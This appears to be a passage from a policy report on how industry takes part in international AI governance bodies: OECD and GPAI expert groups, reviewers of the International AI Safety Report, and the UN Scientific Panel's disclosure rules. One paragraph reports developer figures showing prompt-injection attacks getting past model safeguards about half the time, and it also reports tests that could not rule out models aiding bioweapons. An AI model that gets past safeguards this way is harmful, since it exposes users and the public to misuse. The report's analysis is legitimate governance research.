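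The definitions are broad. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or other legal rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss.

A developer trying to keep its reporting burden low would have wanted narrower definitions. It would probably have removed the word "indirectly", and it would have disliked the paper's example of a company that causes harm before releasing a model, by training it on proprietary material in breach of copyright. So industry either didn't push hard on the definitions or didn't get its way. One possible reason is that the paper creates no duty to report, and each country can still decide which incidents its own rules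 will cover.

### GPAI's individual experts

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 with fifteen founding members, whose governments wanted practical projects more than new principles. They recruited experts differently from the OECD. Each government could nominate up to three people, but anyone with relevant expertise could also apply directly with a CV and a letter, so a company engineer didn't need a nomination from a government or trade body. Government representatives appointed the experts for three-year terms, up to a limit of six per GPAI member, or 174 in total for 28 countries and the EU.

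Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), experts took part as individuals and did not represent any organisation or country. The terms called for balance between industry, science, unions, civil society and international organisations, but did not specify numbers. They also called for balance between experts nominated by governments and experts who had nominated themselves.

GPAI's rules on conflicts of interest were stricter on paper than the OECD's. Before joining, an expert had to declare "the absence of any conflict of interest" and promise to avoid actual, apparent and potential ones. Experts had to recuse themselves wherever self-interest was involved. Governments could remove anyone they found to have a conflict. They could also set up a committee to hear complaints, but didn't have to.

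But it is strange to ask people to declare that they have no conflicts, as GPAI did, because this gives officials nothing to assess. The European Commission's 2018 form required applicants to list their jobs, shares and funding. If "potential" conflicts count, an employee of an AI company who joins a project on responsible AI can't honestly sign GPAI's declaration, and GPAI would have had no experts from AI companies. Yet its terms reserved a seat for industry on the twelve-person Steering Committee. Presumably everyone read the declaration loosely, in which case it didn't screen out many people.

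GPAI's experts had much more control over the final text than the OECD's do. At least three experts led each project, and all of them had to approve its output, so a company employee leading a project could block its report. Governments could comment on drafts, and ministers would later "welcome" the results, but the experts were solely responsible for what they published.

GPAI partly made up for this with openness. Every output had to name the experts who had approved it and describe any contributions from outsiders. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* carries a notice that it reflects the experts' personal opinions, which may differ from those of their organisations. Readers could at least tell that a company's employee listed among the approvers had agreed to the whole output, whereas they cannot tell whether Manyika agreed to all of the UN's report.

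The subjects GPAI covered also made its industry members' commercial interests less of a concern. Its working groups dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and its terms steered them away from high-level policy. The *2023 MEG report* (2023), the experts' annual report, includes climate change and global health among the priorities. A company can have a commercial interest in a climate project, for instance if the project recommends its type of product, but that matters less than its interest in whether governments license its models.

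Funding was another possible channel for industry influence, since projects could accept money or help in kind from outside contributors and the terms didn't exclude AI companies. For any significant contribution through one of GPAI's support centres, the centre had to tell governments in advance, and any one of them could stop it by objecting. GPAI didn't pay its experts. They also covered their own travel, though they could ask their employers for the money, according to GPAI's *Expert participation*. The OECD's network works in much the same way. Microsoft can pay for a trip to Paris more easily than a small charity can, so a group whose membership seems balanced may be less balanced at its meetings.

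### The merger of July 2024

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed, and GPAI's governments extended the hosting to 30 June 2024 to give themselves time to find a lasting solution. They considered setting up a secretariat elsewhere but decided to join forces with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. In a concept note, GPAI (2024) described the new arrangement, which merged the OECD's and GPAI's experts into a single community.

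| | GPAI's terms, 2022 | OECD network's terms, July 2024 | Note on the merged partnership, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts experts forward | Governments, or the experts themselves | Governments, the European Commission and four committees; staff and co-chairs can invite others | Member governments; OECD staff can invite others |
| Whom they speak for | Themselves | Called representatives, but must set aside their nominator's interests | Not specified |
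| Length of service | Three years, renewable | One year, renewable | No limit |
| Conflicts of interest | Declare that there are none; compulsory recusal | Tell staff and co-chairs; optional recusal | No rule of its own |
| Who approves reports | The project's leaders | Government committees | Governments, by consensus |

The merger moved final approval of the partnership's reports from experts to the Plenary, where the governments of all member countries sit as equals. The business, trade union, civil society and technical committees attend as observers, who can speak but not vote. Company employees who led projects used to be able to block a GPAI report, but they can't do so in the Plenary. As an exception, experts can still carry out projects outside the official programme, under a related brand, after governments have had three weeks to comment on the proposal.

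The rules on conflicts of interest, by contrast, seem to have loosened. The concept note contains none, and GPAI's compulsory recusal apparently lapsed along with its old terms. OECD's *About AIGO*, the page on its working party, still links to the terms written for the OECD's own network, under which recusal is optional. No newer terms for the merged community appear to be public. Experts now probably have less control over what the partnership publishes but more freedom to help shape it when they have a conflict of interest.

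By 2026 the partnership had 46 countries and the EU as members, and more than 500 experts, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the latest to join, GPAI (2026) noted after ministers met in New Delhi that February. The expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo continue GPAI's practical work. One of their projects pairs teams building AI systems with mentors, and another helps governments share their data.

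Business is represented at each level of this structure. Senior business representatives attend the ministers' meetings, and business also has observers at the Plenary and seats on the Steering Group, which prepares proposals between meetings. The Steering Group takes no decisions, but under the 2024 note anyone on it can propose projects. The note gives trade unions and civil society the same rights as business. The OECD's current description of the Steering Group mentions business and civil society but not trade unions, possibly for brevity.

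Counting seats, as critics did with the EU's 2018 group, would miss much of industry's involvement here. Industry can suggest a project in the Steering Group, advise on it through company members of an expert group, and comment through Business at OECD when the draft reaches government delegates. Someone worried about capture would point out that most of a report's wording is settled before any delegate reads it, and that few delegates will know enough about training runs to notice omissions.

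At the OECD, unions and civil society can intervene at the same points as business, and governments make the final decision. This is a better safeguard than the UN's Advisory Body had, since nobody outside that body had to approve its report. How well it works depends on whether the union and civil society committees can afford to use their access as fully as business does, which equal formal rights don't guarantee. Requiring consensus among 46 countries and the EU also protects against a bad report more reliably than against a timid one, because any government can stall a strong recommendation it dislikes, including a government that agrees with its own AI companies.

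### Companies reporting on themselves

Companies supply the evidence directly in one part of the OECD's work. In 2023 the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD runs the framework through which these organisations report how they are following the code.

The G7 had asked the OECD to contribute from the start, and the OECD turned to the AI Futures group before the group had formally met. According to the *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023), the OECD held an online roundtable on generative AI on 31 May 2023, led by the group's three co-chairs and attended by prospective members. IBM's Rossi was therefore involved in the OECD's early discussions for the process. However, the roundtable was about generative AI in general, so it is not evidence that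 IBM or anyone else shaped the questions that companies later answered.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and the Japanese telecoms company NTT were among those that reported. The OECD published an analysis of the answers in September 2025. It concluded that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, according to its press release, reprinted in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Many developers described increasingly sophisticated ways of testing for risks, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

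This arrangement avoids the confusion over whom an expert speaks for. Readers know that a report from Google is Google's and can allow for that, which they can't do with a comment made under the Chatham House Rule. But the reports are hard to check. A company that says it does adversarial testing may do a great deal or very little, and since reporting is voluntary, a company with poor practices can choose not to report. The OECD's conclusion about "leading developers" is best read as describing what those developers say they do.

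The OECD has one source that doesn't depend on companies' own accounts, the AI Incidents Monitor, which the incidents group helped develop. The monitor collects cases from the international news media, so readers can compare what a company reports about its safeguards with what journalists have found. It will miss failures that a company noticed but did not disclose.

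## The International AI Safety Report: companies as reviewers

Government delegates approve the OECD's AI reports, but Yoshua Bengio, a scientist at the Université de Montréal, has the final say on the International AI Safety Report. The UK government asked him to chair the project after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. None of the report's writers is listed as working for an AI company. Companies comment on drafts, and a few executives, nominated by their governments, have advised Bengio.

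### Who drafts, who comments and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 short paragraphs of principles and procedures. The government cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration when it announced them.

The Chair begins each edition by deciding its scope and appointing the writers and a group of senior advisers. A secretariat advises him on the appointments and handles administration. Its staff come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025.

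The writers then draft their chapters, and outside specialists read early versions. Bengio and colleagues sent a combined draft of the 2026 edition to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. Under the 2024 procedures, the panel also sees a nearly final version. The Chair and secretariat look for consensus among panel members, and the Chair decides if there is none. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

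| Group | Who chooses them | Power over the text | Company employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | UK government | Decides scope, writers and final wording | No |
| Writing team | Chair | Drafts the text and weighs comments | None listed |
| Senior advisers | Chair | Advise and comment | None listed in 2026 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Comments; can have differing views noted | A few |
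| Company and civil society reviewers | Not stated | Comment | 18 companies in 2026 |

A company reviewer therefore can't block a sentence, and neither can a government. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Industry members of the EU's 2018 group reportedly threatened to walk out, but that tactic wouldn't work with the Safety Report, because the company would lose its chance to comment and the writers would carry on.

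The drawback is that a lot depends on one person's judgement. According to the disclaimer in the January 2025 edition, which the UK government published, the text does not represent the Chair's views, although he had the final decision on its wording. Both can be true, since he was summarising other people's research, but readers can't tell where his own judgement was decisive.

Bengio has interests of his own, though not in selling AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. LawZero's work matters more if governments take the dangers of AI seriously. The report's 2026 edition prints LawZero next to his name, so readers can at least take the affiliation into account.

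### Employers' names, but no declarations of interests

Principle 7 of the 2024 rules calls for transparency about sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The rules don't define an interest or include a recusal procedure. They also provide no form for declaring interests and no committee to read it, whereas the IPCC has both, though its form is confidential.

Contributors have disclosed little more than where they work. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members gives each person's country, name and post. No declaration of interests from a writer, adviser or panel member appears to be public. The European Commission, by contrast, publishes declarations for the experts on its AI Act panel.

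The affiliations listed in the Safety Report can omit an adviser's ties to industry. The interim report and the January 2025 edition both list Andreas Krause, a senior adviser, under ETH Zurich alone, without his AI company, LatticeFlow. There is no sign that he hid it, since it is in his UN biography, but a reader of the Safety Report would have had to look there to find it.

The report does better on the other half of principle 7, the transparency of sources. Its reference lists put an asterisk next to work with industry ties, so readers can see when a claim about a model's safety comes from a developer. This may be more useful than a list of reviewers, because so much of the evidence comes from companies.

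In *Second Key Update*, a supplement from November 2025, for example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent work on safeguards. They thanked three individuals for comments and listed no company reviewers. Yet one of their main charts uses developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards. With ten attempts, attackers still succeeded about half the time. The update also relies on reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their internal tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons. The companies chose what to measure and publish, although these findings are unflattering to them.

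OpenAI affected the January 2025 edition in a similar way without reviewing it. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then released early test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a note to the front of the report, telling policymakers that progress might remain fast or even speed up, and that they should read the report's risk assessments with this in mind. He also warned that nothing was publicly known about how o3 performed in the real world. Adding the note was probably the right decision, since the text would otherwise have been out of date when it appeared. But such a note also means that an announcement can reach governments through the report without the usual review.

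### Executives whom governments nominated

Each government invited to Bletchley could nominate one person to the Expert Advisory Panel. Most chose an official or an academic. For example, Australia's nominee for the 2026 edition was Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). But Japan chose Sony's Hiroaki Kitano, who also sat on the UN's Advisory Body.

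Two others had posts at private firms in January 2025. Mexico's nominee, José Ramón López Portillo, was listed under LobsterTel, having been listed under Q Element in the interim report. The Philippines nominated Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix. With Kitano, they held three of the 33 seats (9%). The lists do not describe what LobsterTel or CirroLytix does, so only Kitano clearly fits the definition of a company member. By July 2025 the Philippine seat was vacant, while Kitano and López Portillo, by then described as LobsterTel's managing director, were still on the panel.

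The rules describe panel members as "nominated representatives" of their countries and don't mention serving in a personal capacity. Kitano was therefore Japan's representative on this panel, whereas on the UN's Advisory Body he was supposed to speak only for himself. He worked for Sony throughout. A government may have good reasons to send an engineer from a large company, especially if its civil servants know little about AI. But the rules don't require it to consider whether the nominee has a conflict of interest, and they don't let the Chair refuse a nominee.

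Panel members see more of the process than company reviewers do. The panel is supposed to meet at least twice per report, and Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, thanked it for helping to shape the interim report's scope and for commenting on the full draft. Unlike company reviewers, panel members can also have their disagreements noted. So a Sony executive on the panel had a formal right that OpenAI and Google DeepMind lack, even though the report is mostly about the kind of model those two companies build.

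This right probably doesn't give Kitano much power in practice. The Chair can overrule any panel member, and in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". The organisers were less careful in their launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), where they called the edition "backed by" the panel, which makes it sound as if its members had endorsed the findings.

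### From no company reviewers to eighteen

In a note at the end of the May 2024 interim report, Bengio wrote that the team had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". The exclusion was incomplete, because Kitano, López Portillo and Ligot were already on the panel that commented on the draft. He apparently meant to exclude companies as such, not the people governments had sent.

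In the same note he announced that this would change. Companies had driven most of the recent progress in AI, he wrote, and their researchers also published work on risk that the report cited. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. By January 2025 fourteen companies were reviewing the text. Reviewing differs from submitting evidence because reviewers see the report's assessment before publication and can argue with it.

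| | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Company reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society reviewers | No formal list; five UK organisations thanked, one of them a government institute | 19 | 30 |
| Countries with a panel nominee | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Appendix of differing views | Two notes, both from Ireland's nominee | None in the contents | None in the contents |

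The United States, the missing country in 2026, did not back the second edition, although a lawyer from its Commerce Department was on the July 2025 list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a notice on Bengio's website, gives the figure as 29 nations, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU.

The company list also changed between the two editions. OpenAI, Domyn, Digital Umuganda, HumAIn, Qhala and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, joined in 2026. Shutterstock, Lelapa AI and Zhipu no longer appeared. Zhipu had been the only Chinese developer among the reviewers, so the 2026 edition had none, although China still had a nominee on the panel. Neither edition lists Amazon or Elon Musk's xAI. The organisers don't explain how they chose reviewers or say whether anyone declined.

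These 18 companies have different interests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI build the large models that governments might regulate. Deloitte, a consultancy, earns fees by helping clients manage risk, so it might benefit from a report that makes AI look hazardous. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so its interest in the chapter on them is presumably quite different from OpenAI's.

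In the 2026 lists, civil society outnumbered companies 30 to 18. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association that represents India's software companies. Counting NASSCOM with the companies changes the totals to 29 and 19. Civil society is still well ahead, but the labels are no more reliable here than in the OECD's profiles.

A third list names 71 "informal reviewers" without their employers, which makes it harder to interpret. One is James Manyika, the Google executive who co-chaired the UN's Advisory Body. The other two lists name Microsoft and Meta but not the people there who read the draft. This matters because a company's safety researchers would probably comment quite differently from its lobbyists. Adding employers to the informal list would take an afternoon, and principle 7 seems to require it.

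The number of reviewers matters less here than it would on a body that votes, because thirty reviewers have no more power over the wording than one. The quality of their comments matters more, as does whether the writers can check them. A large developer can give each chapter to a specialist, while a small charity may have one person to read everything. If a developer tells the writers that a passage on its own safeguards is out of date, it may well be right.

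Such a comment is hard to use openly, though. The 2024 principles allow writers to cite work that hasn't been peer reviewed, but only if the source is of high quality, and a private remark about unpublished tests is not a source. The writers could ignore the comment. If they instead added a "may" or dropped an example because of it, no reference would show why. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the replies to them, so outsiders can check for such changes. No comments from the Safety Report's reviewers appear to be public.

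The UK government overstated the first edition's independence from industry and governments. On its web page for the report, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It also praised the valuable input of industry leaders and said that the writers had included feedback where needed. Including feedback lets it influence the text, so it would have been accurate to say only that no company or government had control.

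### Where the writers work

The 2026 edition lists 33 writers, including the two lead writers and the contributors of single sections. Fourteen are listed under a university. Most of the others come from research institutes, think tanks and groups such as Epoch AI and Apollo Research, and two are listed as independent. None is listed under a company whose main business is developing or selling AI. The list does not show past jobs or whether developers pay any of these research groups for testing or other work.

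Civil society was much more involved in the writing than industry. Five of the organisations that reviewed the 2026 draft also had someone on the writing team: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Carnegie Endowment. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray led a chapter. None of the companies that reviewed the draft had anyone on the writing team. Concerns about outside interests apply to these groups too, since several of them exist to reduce the risks that the report assesses, and their funding and influence may depend on how serious those risks seem.

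Pascale Fung, a senior adviser to the report, joined Meta, and Olubayo Adekanmbi, another contributor, joined a firm called EqualyzAI. The January 2025 edition notes that both contributed before starting their new jobs. This suggests that the organisers expected advisers to stop when they joined a company, although the 2024 rules don't require it. Neither is a senior adviser in the 2026 edition.

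### Ireland's two objections

The only differing views in the interim report's appendix came from Ciarán Seoighe, then at Science Foundation Ireland, who thought the tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but worried that its language could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that they would therefore take the report less seriously.

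He also wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, the spread of information and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory approaches that could reduce harms in these areas. He called it a significant omission that the draft did not discuss human rights assessments carried out before companies build and deploy AI systems.

An AI company would probably welcome the first note and dislike the second. Nothing connects Seoighe to a company, and the combination makes more sense as the view of a public research funder. The three nominees with posts at firms had the same right to record disagreements in the appendix but did not. Either they were satisfied with the draft or they had settled their objections earlier, and outsiders cannot tell which without minutes of the panel's meetings.

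The next edition opens somewhat more warmly. Its introductory page states that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. The interim report's equivalent page has no such sentence. Seoighe might have prompted the addition, but fourteen companies had also read the draft by then, and the writers may have decided on their own that the point was true and worth making. Published review comments would probably show why it was added.

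His second note had less success in the long run. The January 2025 edition had sections on privacy, bias, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition has no separate sections on these topics because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable systems. They left human rights and fairness largely to other assessments, including the UN Scientific Panel's.

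The UK government's web page for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, presents the airing of dissent as a form of transparency. That is fair for the panel, whose members have a right to air dissent, but not for the writers and senior advisers, who lack that right and include people with very different opinions about AI. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors jointly state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Readers learn that experts disagree, and often what about, but not which contributors hold which view.

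### Critics who want less industry, and critics who want less alarm

There is little published criticism of the company reviewers, and Bengio made the best case against them when he excluded companies in 2024. When he later invited them, he explained why their knowledge is useful but not why their conflicts of interest had stopped being a problem. The implied answer is that conflicts do less harm when reviewers can only comment, which is reasonable as long as the report's writers can recognise self-serving comments.

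Critics have directed their complaints about industry at the UN rather than at the Safety Report. Writing about the Scientific Panel in Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues distinguish between independence from industry and independence from states. The Safety Report is fairly independent of states, since the Chair can overrule every government's nominee, but the secretariat that collates comments from the report's panel and coordinates the resulting edits is partly inside a UK government institute. On industry, the rule that reviewers can only comment is a strong protection, and the obvious gap is the lack of declarations.

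Critics on the other side say the project pays too much attention to extreme risks. Seoighe's remark about tone is a mild version of this complaint, and the 2026 report's narrower scope strengthens it. A report on emerging risks has room for biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but much less for biased hiring systems or the use of artists' work in training data without their consent.

The two complaints partly overlap. AI companies have a lot to lose on copyright, privacy and market concentration, so a suspicious reader could see the narrower scope as a favour to them. Bengio wrote that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation", without saying who took part. But the risks that remain are the ones most likely to persuade a government to license or restrict the largest models. A company lobbying for its own interests would surely have preferred to lose the chapter on those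 risks and keep the one on the environment.

Bengio's stated reasons are that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement the UN's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had proposed a similar division well before, with a separate report on the risks of advanced AI, because having one organisation run both reports could compromise its speed, focus and independence. This division addresses the complaint about scope reasonably well, provided that the UN's panel covers what the Safety Report has dropped. It doesn't address Seoighe's point about tone, and a report limited to the most alarming subjects may well read as more negative than before.

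### Rules that nobody seems to have renewed

The procedures in the 2024 rules, including the Chair's final decision and the panel's right to have differing views noted, apply to "the first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The organisers were supposed to review and update the rules before publishing any more.

No updated version of the rules appears to be public. The UK government's page for them records one change since February 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. The 2026 edition includes a short account of the process. It confirms that the writers had full discretion under the Chair's leadership and describes the role of company reviewers, which the 2024 rules don't mention. The account doesn't mention differing views. Panel members may still have that right by custom, but a nominee who wanted to use it would have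 trouble citing a rule to support it.

The organisers do not appear to have announced any change to the process since the second edition came out in February 2026. The larger open question is who will run the report. The UK has promised to provide the secretariat until governments agree on a permanent international host. The Carnegie Endowment suggested three candidates: the network of national AI safety institutes, whose own future was uncertain; the OECD, which has done similar work but has a limited membership; and the International Science Council, which is less entangled in geopolitics but has less secure funding.

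If the Safety Report moved to the OECD and followed the organisation's usual procedures, government committees would have the final say instead of Bengio's successor. Companies would have a permanent channel to those committees through Business at OECD.

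## How the UN wrote a disclosure rule for its Scientific Panel on AI

The organisers of the Safety Report ask contributors for little more than an employer's name. But when the UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel in August 2025, governments required every candidate to disclose conflicts of interest. They took more than seven months to agree on the resolution (79/325), and for part of that time the draft made disclosure optional.

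In September 2024, governments agreed in the UN's Global Digital Compact to create the panel, but they left its size and rules for later. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the talks and issued the drafts. Governments went through the first full draft five times before the ambassadors revised it, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), and three more revisions followed.

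### The clause, draft by draft

The talks began without a disclosure rule. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised governments' early views, described independent experts chosen for merit and impartiality and a committee to oversee the selection, but did not mention declarations of interests.

The rule first appeared three weeks later in the zero draft, the first full text, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) reprinted in its response. It required candidates to provide "full disclosure" of relevant interests as part of their nomination. It applied to both the committee of 20 experts that the Secretary-General would have appointed under this draft and the advisory committee of 40 that the General Assembly would have elected.

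Revision 1 replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40. An Independent Appointment Committee would have chosen the members, according to CADE's summary, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A new assembly of governments would have elected half of that committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half.

| Text | Disclosure by candidates | Limit on seats | Private donations |
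|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
| Zero draft, 19 March | "Shall" disclose interests at nomination | None | Welcome |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Not covered in CADE's summary | None in CADE's summary | Not covered in CADE's summary |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Assembly "encourages" disclosure of "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, at nomination and afterwards | None | Welcome |
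| Revision 3, 24 June | Must disclose conflicts, at nomination and afterwards | Two per nationality | Welcome, but must be public |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in revision 3 | Two per affiliation | As in revision 3 |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in revision 3 | Two per nationality and two per affiliation | As in revision 3 |

The softer verb, "encourages," appears in the second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution, though it could date from the first. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the main changes between the two revisions, and disclosure isn't among them. This suggests the verb was already in the first revision, but it is weak evidence because the list is selective. Under the "encourages" wording, a candidate could have disclosed nothing and still been eligible.

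Nobody appears to have publicly explained the change. CADE noted that revision 2 had less detail than earlier versions on the panel and the annual policy dialogue created alongside it, so the ambassadors may have been cutting anything that any government disliked. The requirement returned twenty days later in the UN General Assembly's third revision.

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out revision 4 as the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Under this "silence procedure", a text counts as agreed if nobody objects. Somebody presumably objected, since the version that the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August is different. The objection may not have been about the panel's members, because revision 4 also provided for governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance, which the final text reduces to consultations on "common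 understandings".

### What candidates have to disclose

The disclosure rule in Resolution 79/325 covers "all conflicts of interest", which "could include" financial, professional and personal interests that may affect a candidate's impartiality or independence. The zero draft covered the interests themselves, so a candidate with shares in a chip maker would have listed them and let someone else decide whether they mattered. Under the final wording, the candidate could decide that the shares aren't a conflict and leave them out.

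The resolution's wording may matter little in practice, because an application form can include questions about specific interests regardless. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel also describes the duty broadly, as covering any interest that "could create" a conflict.

The three adjectives that governments dropped after revision 2 described different kinds of conflict. A member who owns shares in an AI company while drafting a chapter on AI licences has an actual conflict. If the member is only discussing a job with that company, the conflict is potential. If the member's sister runs the company, outsiders may reasonably perceive a conflict even if the two never talk about work. The final text still covers potential conflicts because it includes interests that "may" affect impartiality, but a candidate who feels unaffected by a sister's job could honestly leave it undisclosed.

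The final text is better than the zero draft on timing because it requires members to keep disclosing conflicts of interest after their appointment. A member who changed employer, as Nazneen Rajani did while on the Advisory Body, would have to declare any new conflict.

### Two seats per employer

No General Assembly draft before revision 3 limited how many members could share an employer or a nationality, though the zero draft split the advisory committee's seats equally among the UN's regional groups. Revision 3 allowed at most two members of the same nationality and barred UN employees. Revision 4 replaced "nationality" with "affiliation", so ten Americans could have served if two came from each of five employers. The final text combines the two limits.

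Two employees of one company can therefore sit on the panel together. If they share a nationality, they fill all of their country's places. A third employee of the same company can't join, whatever their nationality.

The limit on affiliation stops one company from dominating the panel but does little to restrict the total number of industry members. The Advisory Body's five company members each came from a different company, so the rule would have allowed all of them.

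Many of the largest AI developers are American, but the nationality limit applies to the panel's members, not their employers. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four of the 40 eventual members at big US technology companies. The panel can have only two Americans, so at least two of those four must count as nationals of other countries.

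The resolution doesn't define "affiliation" either. It isn't clear whether employees of Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub would count together toward the limit of two, or how to count a professor who spends one day a week at a company. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) repeats the limit without answering these questions.

### Donations from companies

The resolution gives the Scientific Panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to support it "within existing resources", and members are unpaid. In the same text, governments encourage states, the private sector, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily, for example by paying for travel by people from developing countries. AI companies may therefore help fund a panel that assesses their products.

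Since revision 3, the text has provided for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The phrase is part of a sentence that only encourages donors, but governments clearly meant it as a condition. They did not specify who should publish the contributions, how soon, or whether to include amounts. They also set no upper limit on contributions.

Making donors public is still a safeguard, and the Advisory Body's terms had no similar requirement for its own donors. But governments did not require panel members' declarations of interests to be public, which looks odd by comparison. A newspaper could find out that a company had paid for a member's flight to Geneva and never learn that the member owned shares in the company.

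### What business asked for

ICC wanted company scientists on the panel because many AI breakthroughs come from the private sector. It welcomed the personal-capacity rule and the disclosure clause, writing that each "ensures the impartial work of the Panel". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include internet and telecommunications companies, had endorsed ICC's comments at a consultation in February. In its written response, CCIA (2025) called it "essential that the Panel include representatives from industry".

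ICC also wanted the drafters to make clear that the panel would only collect and explain existing research, not do its own. That somewhat weakens ICC's case for company seats, because a panel that summarises published studies mostly needs people who can judge them, and universities have plenty of those people. Company scientists would still be useful, since they may know that a published result is out of date or that a test is easy to game.

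Both associations also used the word "representatives", which doesn't fit members who serve in a personal capacity. They may have used it loosely. If they meant it literally, they were asking for a different kind of seat from the one in the draft, even though ICC praised the personal-capacity rule and CCIA left it in place in its markup.

A member can obey both rules and still draft the report while holding shares in an AI company, so ICC's claim that the rules ensure impartiality is too strong. The United Nations makes nearly the same argument in its FAQ but says more carefully that the rules "help" to keep the panel's advice impartial.

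Public submissions from industry suggest that companies were not behind the weakening of the disclosure rule in revision 2. ICC welcomed the clause, and CCIA edited the zero draft line by line but left the clause unchanged. These documents would not show private lobbying of diplomats, but companies had little reason to oppose a rule that asks their employees to state what is already on their CVs.

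### What campaigners asked for

Access Now, ARTICLE 19, five other organisations and three individuals wrote to the ambassadors on 4 April. In the letter, Derechos Digitales' *Written Follow-up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), they asked for "concrete strong safeguards to prevent corporate capture and/or state dominance". The only safeguard against corporate capture they specified was to make disclosure a continuing duty.

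The signatories were right that a one-time declaration becomes outdated, and the final text includes the continuing duty to disclose that they asked for. But that duty is a modest defence against capture. They didn't ask for declarations to be published or reviewed, or for members with a conflict of interest to withdraw from drafting. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked to keep company employees off the panel, but the signatories did not.

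One reason is probably that the campaigners were more worried about governments. Most of their points about the panel concern the proposed advisory committee, whose members the General Assembly would have elected. They feared that it could "mediate or neutralise" what the experts wrote. They also defended the "multistakeholder" tradition in UN internet policy, in which companies, campaigners and engineers take part alongside states, so they couldn't easily argue for keeping companies off the panel. CCIA wanted the word "multistakeholder" in the resolution.

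Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published on 17 June, has a similar emphasis. The group, which had signed the April letter, called revision 2 a "clear regression" because the draft dropped the appointment committee and reduced the role of outsiders, but didn't mention that disclosure had become voluntary. Governments restored the disclosure requirement a week later.

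### Two proposals from academics

Early on, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025) at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden proposed an independent ethics committee to oversee nominations and make sure that candidates' conflicts were "transparently addressed". Their paper, *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, also called for the UN to publish its criteria and justify its choices. It suggested fixed annual funding from the UN so that the panel wouldn't depend on donors. The concern was dependence on governments, but dependence on companies would be at least as awkward.

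The proposed ethics committee would have read the declarations. The proposal doesn't say who would appoint the committee, and governments later couldn't agree on questions of this kind. The proposal also covers only the selection of members, so a conflict that arose in a member's second year, or over one particular chapter, would need a separate procedure.

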